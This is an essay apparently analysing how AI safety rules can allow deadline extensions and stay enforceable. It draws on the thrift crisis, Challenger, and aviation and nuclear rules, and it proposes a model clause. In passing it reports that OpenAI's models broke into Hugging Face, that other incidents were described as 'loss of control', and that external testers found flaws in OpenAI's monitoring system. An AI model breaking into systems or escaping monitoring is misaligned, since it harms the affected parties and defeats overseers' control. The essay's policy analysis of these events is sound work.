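American savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. A thrift's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is supposed to absorb such losses. The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, reduced the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% between 1980 and 1982, and then let many thrifts operate below the new minimum.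 GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) counted 445 that received this forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986.

The regulator hoped that thrifts would recover if they had time, but an insolvent thrift's owners had almost nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets of $95 million. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurance fund pays $5 million.

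Suppose the owners can make an investment with a 30% chance of gaining $20 million and a 70% chance of losing $20 million. On average it loses $8 million. But if it succeeds, the thrift has $115 million and the owners keep $15 million. If it fails, the owners still get nothing, and the insurer pays $25 million.

| | Close now | Make the investment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' expected value | $0 | $4.5 million | +$4.5 million |
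| Insurer's expected cost | $5 million | $17.5 million | +$12.5 million |

If the same thrift had assets of $120 million, its owners would refuse the investment, because it would reduce their $20 million stake to $12 million on average. Capital therefore encourages caution as well as absorbing losses, and the regulator had relaxed the capital rules for the thrifts whose owners had the most reason to gamble. Depositors had little reason to object, because the government insured their money.

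By 1988, 497 thrifts owed a total of about $26 billion more than they held in assets, according to GAO's *Budgetary Implications of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (1988), and they were still losing money. Blum (1989), then acting director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told the Senate that March that the government had committed about $40 billion over three years to deal with nearly 300 insolvent thrifts, and that about 350 more were still insolvent.

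### What the delay cost

*The Cost of Forbearance During the Thrift Crisis*, a June 1991 Congressional Budget Office memorandum, put the cost of bailing out 1,130 thrifts at $127 billion, of which $66 billion came from failing to close them as soon as they became insolvent, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. On these figures, prompt closure would have cost $61 billion.

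The estimate compares what the government paid, or expected to pay, with a projection of what immediate closure would have cost. The projection was open to dispute because a thrift's accounts might not show what its mortgages were worth. One critic accused CBO of simply subtracting each thrift's book value at insolvency from the final bill. *Budget office took pains in estimating bailout*, a reply in American Banker, denied this and noted that CBO had warned in its memorandum that such a calculation would misstate the losses.

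Two other assumptions matter more. CBO counted only thrifts that had failed or were expected to fail, so its estimate leaves out any savings from thrifts that recovered because they had extra time. These savings were probably too small to change the conclusion. Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, wrote that most troubled thrifts never recovered, though he was arguing against forbearance for banks.

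CBO also assumed that the government could have closed every thrift promptly. The insurance fund didn't have enough money to do that, and Congress was slow to provide more. Some of the $66 billion cost therefore resulted from this lack of money as well as from lenient supervision.

The regulators also had their own reasons to wait. According to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess*, the official accounts left out losses that the insurance fund would eventually have to cover, which protected the reputations and careers of top officials. Delay also reduced the profits of healthy thrifts, which had to compete with insolvent ones.

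### Four explanations, four cases

There are four obvious candidates for what separates the two systems that work from the two that failed.

| Case | Limit fixed in advance | Known failure rates | Independent decider | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | Yes | Mostly | Partly; the airline approves its own first extension | Yes |
| Nuclear completion times | Yes | For components, but not for core damage | Yes | Yes, unless the NRC agrees to more time |
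| Challenger's seals | No; it rose with the damage | No | No | Each waiver covered one flight, with no limit on renewals |
| Savings and loans | Yes, but the regulator lowered it | Partly; accounts hid some losses | On paper | No |

A limit fixed in advance isn't enough, because the regulator may be able to change it. Thrifts had a minimum capital requirement all along, but their regulator changed it when many of them could no longer meet it. The FAA can also change its equipment lists, but it normally does so for a whole type of aircraft, without the pressure of a flight waiting to leave. Kydland and Prescott expected this benefit from rules that are slow to change.

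The lack of known failure rates helps to explain the Challenger accident. Airlines have many identical aircraft and long repair records, but NASA had only two dozen flights and did not fully understand how the booster joint sealed. Developers of advanced AI models also lack data like the airlines'. NASA ignored some of the evidence it did have. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The joint that failed was at about 31°F. Ignorance explains the savings and loan case much less well, because officials knew that hundreds of the institutions were insolvent and left them open.

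Whether the decider was independent explains Challenger well, because Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, but it explains the other cases less well. The Bank Board was legally separate from the thrifts, yet it waited because closing them would have exposed its own failures and required money it didn't have. An independent decider is useful only if it can refuse without serious harm to itself. Airlines approve their own first extensions without any obvious harm, probably because these are short and the FAA decides on the next one.

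Automatic expiry comes closest to distinguishing the cases in each pair. If nobody acts, a faulty aircraft stays on the ground and a reactor shuts down, whereas insolvent thrifts stayed open. But Mulloy's waivers also expired, each after one flight, and he issued new ones. Expiry therefore protects people only if renewals are limited or someone other than the issuer has to approve them.

In 1991, Congress set both a fixed limit and a deadline for banks that run short of capital. Regulators must take specific steps as a bank's capital falls. Within 90 days of its capital reaching a critical level, they must normally close the bank or take other action that would better protect the deposit insurance fund. GAO found in 2011 that these rules did not prevent heavy losses after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. A deadline triggered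 by low capital can therefore start too late.

The pairs also differ in how much disruption stopping would cause. An airline can replace one grounded aircraft, and the electricity grid can usually manage without one reactor. NASA would have had to stop its whole shuttle programme, perhaps for years, and the Bank Board would have had to close hundreds of thrifts, which its insurer couldn't afford. Acharya and Yorulmazer described this problem of firms that fail together. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid it partly by dealing with most faults one at a time, while acting on them still causes little disruption.

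## How can an AI safety rule allow leeway and remain enforceable?

A safety rule can allow extra time and stay enforceable if it sets the terms before anyone asks for an extension and requires the company to stop something when the time runs out. Aircraft equipment lists work this way. Some of their terms would be hard to copy for AI, but most don't depend on the technology.

### Where the comparisons break down

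Aviation and nuclear regulators can base repair deadlines on long records of equipment failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so a regulator could allow 30 days for a late evaluation but couldn't calculate that 30 days is safe and 60 is not.

The tests are also immature. That supports some leeway, because a few more days can improve a misleading test, as Anthropic said of its three-day delay. But it also counts against leeway, because a company can truthfully claim at every deadline that its test could be better. Railroads could not use this excuse as easily, because an inspector could count the radios they had installed.

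Few people outside AI companies can check the companies' work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

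The hazard can also grow during an extension. An aircraft's broken radio aid is about as dangerous on the tenth day as on the first, but an AI developer usually keeps training and may have a much more capable model by the end of the extension than when the regulator granted it.

These differences make it hard to use another industry's numbers, but its procedures are easier to adopt because a regulator can limit renewals or require a second signature without knowing any failure rates.

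### How much a model can change during an extension

One rough measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If the doubling time is *T*, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during an extension of length *d*.

The table compares Anthropic's figure with two from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026): 89 days for the trend since 2024 and about seven months for the trend since 2019.

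| Extra time | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 4.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 16 months | 44-fold | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, and the EU postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best model had already reached.

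The length of task a model can complete doesn't determine how much risk it poses. A model that can work for twice as long may have better safeguards and do less harm, and a small improvement could matter more than a large one if it lets a model help an amateur build a weapon. The 16-fold figure also doesn't apply to most of what the EU postponed. Hiring software, for example, doesn't improve by itself, and the harm from leaving it unregulated depends mainly on how many people it treats unfairly. The figure is relevant to duties on frontier models, which the EU did not postpone.

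The formula can still help a regulator choose a maximum extension. If task length should grow by no more than a quarter during the extension, the limit is *T* × log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32*T*. That is 39 days for a four-month doubling time, 29 days for METR's faster trend and 69 days for its slower one. A quarter is an arbitrary threshold, but these limits suggest an extension for testing a frontier model should last weeks rather than many months.

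### Conditions for granting leeway

The rule should state in advance which reasons justify more time. A faulty test or a missing technical standard is a good reason, but being unready is not, so companies can't gain time by neglecting to prepare. AI changes so fast that lawmakers will fail to foresee some good reasons, and a narrow list would exclude them. A broad phrase like "technical necessity" would allow almost any reason. A reasonable compromise is a short list, with extensions for other reasons only if an outsider approves.

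Whoever approves a delay should not benefit from it. One objection from AI companies is that there are too few qualified outsiders. According to GovAI's reviewers, Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broad external reviews. The reviewers reply that committing to work with such organisations would help to create them.

The other objection is secrecy. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this. Whoever approves an extension, however, needs to know much less than whoever evaluates the model, often only the reason for the delay, the new date and the interim safeguards. A company can usually explain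 these without revealing the model's design.

An extension also needs a fixed end. A company facing a firm date may run a bad test to finish on time, much as Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under deadlines skipped public comment. A rule can reduce this risk by limiting what the company does while the test is late. When a repair takes too long, the FAA keeps the aircraft on the ground and lets the mechanics finish properly. A developer could likewise take as long as it needed over an evaluation if it released no stronger model in the meantime.

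Interim safeguards are harder to design for AI than for aircraft, because a company that hasn't finished testing a model doesn't know which protections the model needs. The company can at least keep existing safeguards in place and not give the model to more people. Such a freeze is fairly easy to check but can be expensive. A company that holds back a popular model for a month loses sales, and may permanently lose some customers if competitors face no such rule. This is a good reason to keep freezes short and apply them to every developer.

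Publishing each extension lets outsiders count them. But a notice that a model's biological tests are unfinished could attract people who want to misuse the model, and a company that fears bad publicity may hide the delay. The first problem is manageable if the public notice gives only the dates, the general reason and the safeguards, while the approver sees the details. To discourage companies from hiding delays, the penalty for failing to give notice should be higher than the penalty for being late.

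A second failure should have heavier consequences than the first, as it does for American cities with too much ozone. But regulators find it hard to impose harsh penalties when most of an industry is late, and the threat of them may encourage careless testing. A moderate penalty that applies automatically is probably more credible than a severe one that an official has to decide to impose.

### Three extensions compared

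The table applies these conditions to three cases: Anthropic's security project, whose deadline the company moved from May to September 2026; the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties; and an airline's deferral of a repair for up to ten days.

| Condition | Anthropic's security project | EU postponement | Aircraft repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds stated in advance | No, only a promise to "strive to avoid" weakening goals it can't carry out | No | Yes, in an approved list |
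| Approver who doesn't benefit | No | Partly; lawmakers decided, but EU institutions were among those running late | Not for the first extension; the FAA decides on later ones |
| Fixed end | Yes, but the company can move it again | Yes, but lawmakers can move it again | Yes |
| Interim safeguards | None required, though staff moved to other security work | None | Yes, for many items |
| Publication | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | The airline should notify the FAA |
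| Stronger consequence for a second failure | None | None | The aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA agrees to more time |

The AI cases are strongest on publication, but the aircraft repair is stronger on almost everything else. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its project was a voluntary plan for future security and the delay did not suspend any existing protection. But the case shows the limits of publication, since nobody outside the company could refuse the extension or attach conditions to it.

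### A model clause

The following clause is one way to apply the conditions to a late evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The numbers are illustrative. "Reviewer" means a public body, or an organisation that a public body chooses and pays.

1. A developer must complete an evaluation of its most capable model every 90 days.
2. A developer that will miss the due date must publish a notice by that date. The notice must give the reason, the expected completion date and the safeguards in force.
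3. The developer then has seven extra days if it has found a fault in the test, lost the use of essential equipment, or needs more time to draw out the model's full abilities.
4. The reviewer may allow more time, for these or other reasons, up to 30 days after the due date. If the reviewer does not reply, the developer gets no additional time.
5. From the due date until it completes the evaluation, the developer may not release a more capable model, use one internally except for testing, or weaken its safeguards. The reviewer decides whether a model is more capable.
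6. A developer that exceeds its extra time pays a daily fine, which doubles if it gave no notice. A developer that breaks rule 5 must also withdraw the new model until it has evaluated it, and pay a penalty at least equal to the revenue the model earned.
7. A second breach within two years doubles all fines and removes the seven extra days for the following year.

Suppose an evaluation is due on 1 March. A few days earlier, engineers discover that their prompts elicit too little of the model's ability, so they improve the test and finish on 4 March. The developer publishes its notice on time and uses three of the seven days it is allowed. It needs no approval and pays nothing, but the delay is on the public record and the developer can't release a stronger model for those three days. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by less than 2% in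 that time.

The developer could ask lawmakers for a longer interval between evaluations but, unlike Anthropic in 2024, couldn't give itself one.

Now suppose the developer finishes on 30 April, 60 days late, and releases a stronger model on 10 April. Even if the reviewer had granted the full 30 days, the developer would owe a daily fine from 1 April. The release would break rule 5, as would a release on any other day since 1 March, including during the permitted extension. The developer must withdraw the new model and evaluate it. Otherwise the report of 30 April would cover only the old model, which many customers would have stopped using.

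If the new model earned $5 million a day for 20 days, the developer would make $100 million from the breach. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be a minor business expense by comparison, so the clause also requires the developer to give up the revenue.

The clause would still have gaps. A developer could claim that an update isn't a new model, as Google did with Deep Think, and the reviewer would need enough expertise to reject a bad argument. The clause also sets no standard for the quality of testing, so a developer that ran a careless test by day 90 would comply.

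### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to bring in outsiders who could do part of the reviewer's job. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. On 12 September, he pledged to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, partly so that they could "verify adherence to our safety measures". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

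Anthropic acted on its pledge in October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

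Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. The evaluators can probably find problems in the areas they have time to study, but they are too few to cover the whole company.

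Evaluators' independence also varies. Anthropic requires evaluators to be economically independent of the company they assess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Yet it chose the consultancy Accenture, pays for its work and runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against other significant business ties of this kind.

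OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It had already let one researcher from each of the non-profits METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

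On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce has a six-week assignment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four will test whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That job is the most relevant to leeway, because an evaluator doing it might notice a missed deadline or a test that the company had quietly dropped.

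Neither company has said that its evaluators can refuse an extension or stop a release. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) similarly argued that Amodei's pledge lets others verify what Anthropic does but does not make it slow down. Embedded evaluators therefore make it harder for a company to hide the leeway it gives itself, but the company still decides how much to take.

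### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become full safety cases, but expects it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

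Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a report, to which the training team must respond. The reviewers are senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. 卜 reports these details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

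This proposal addresses leeway by changing who bears the burden of a delay. If an evaluation is late and the model is already on sale, the public carries the extra risk, whereas the developer has to wait if training can't continue without the safety documents. Giving each reviewer a veto also makes it harder to approve a weak case than to reject it.

But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, so determined leaders could still accept a weak argument. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. That is some evidence that the company will accept a delay, though outsiders can't tell how close the decision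 was.

### Mandatory tests and audits

A law could give the decision to someone outside the company. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for such a law in June 2026. Qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the FAA can with aircraft. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) said that OpenAI also wanted mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

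Amodei's proposal goes furthest on leeway because the agency could refuse to let a company proceed. Audits mainly improve disclosure when the auditor lacks that power, as with those Illinois will require from 2028. They can show that a developer missed a deadline, but someone else has to act on the finding. A court may do so, though usually long after the event. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, months after the Hugging Face break-in, which the state's attorney general described as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the suit).

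An agency with the power to block models would also need a rule for late tests. Only a few small organisations can currently test models, so developers might have to queue for them, as medical device makers did for Europe's notified bodies. The agency would have to choose between holding back models that may be safe and letting untested ones through. If it held them back, developers could reasonably complain that they were being penalised for somebody else's delay. The agency could reduce these problems by hiring and training testers before testing becomes mandatory, and by giving extra time only to developers that had submitted complete applications by a fixed date.
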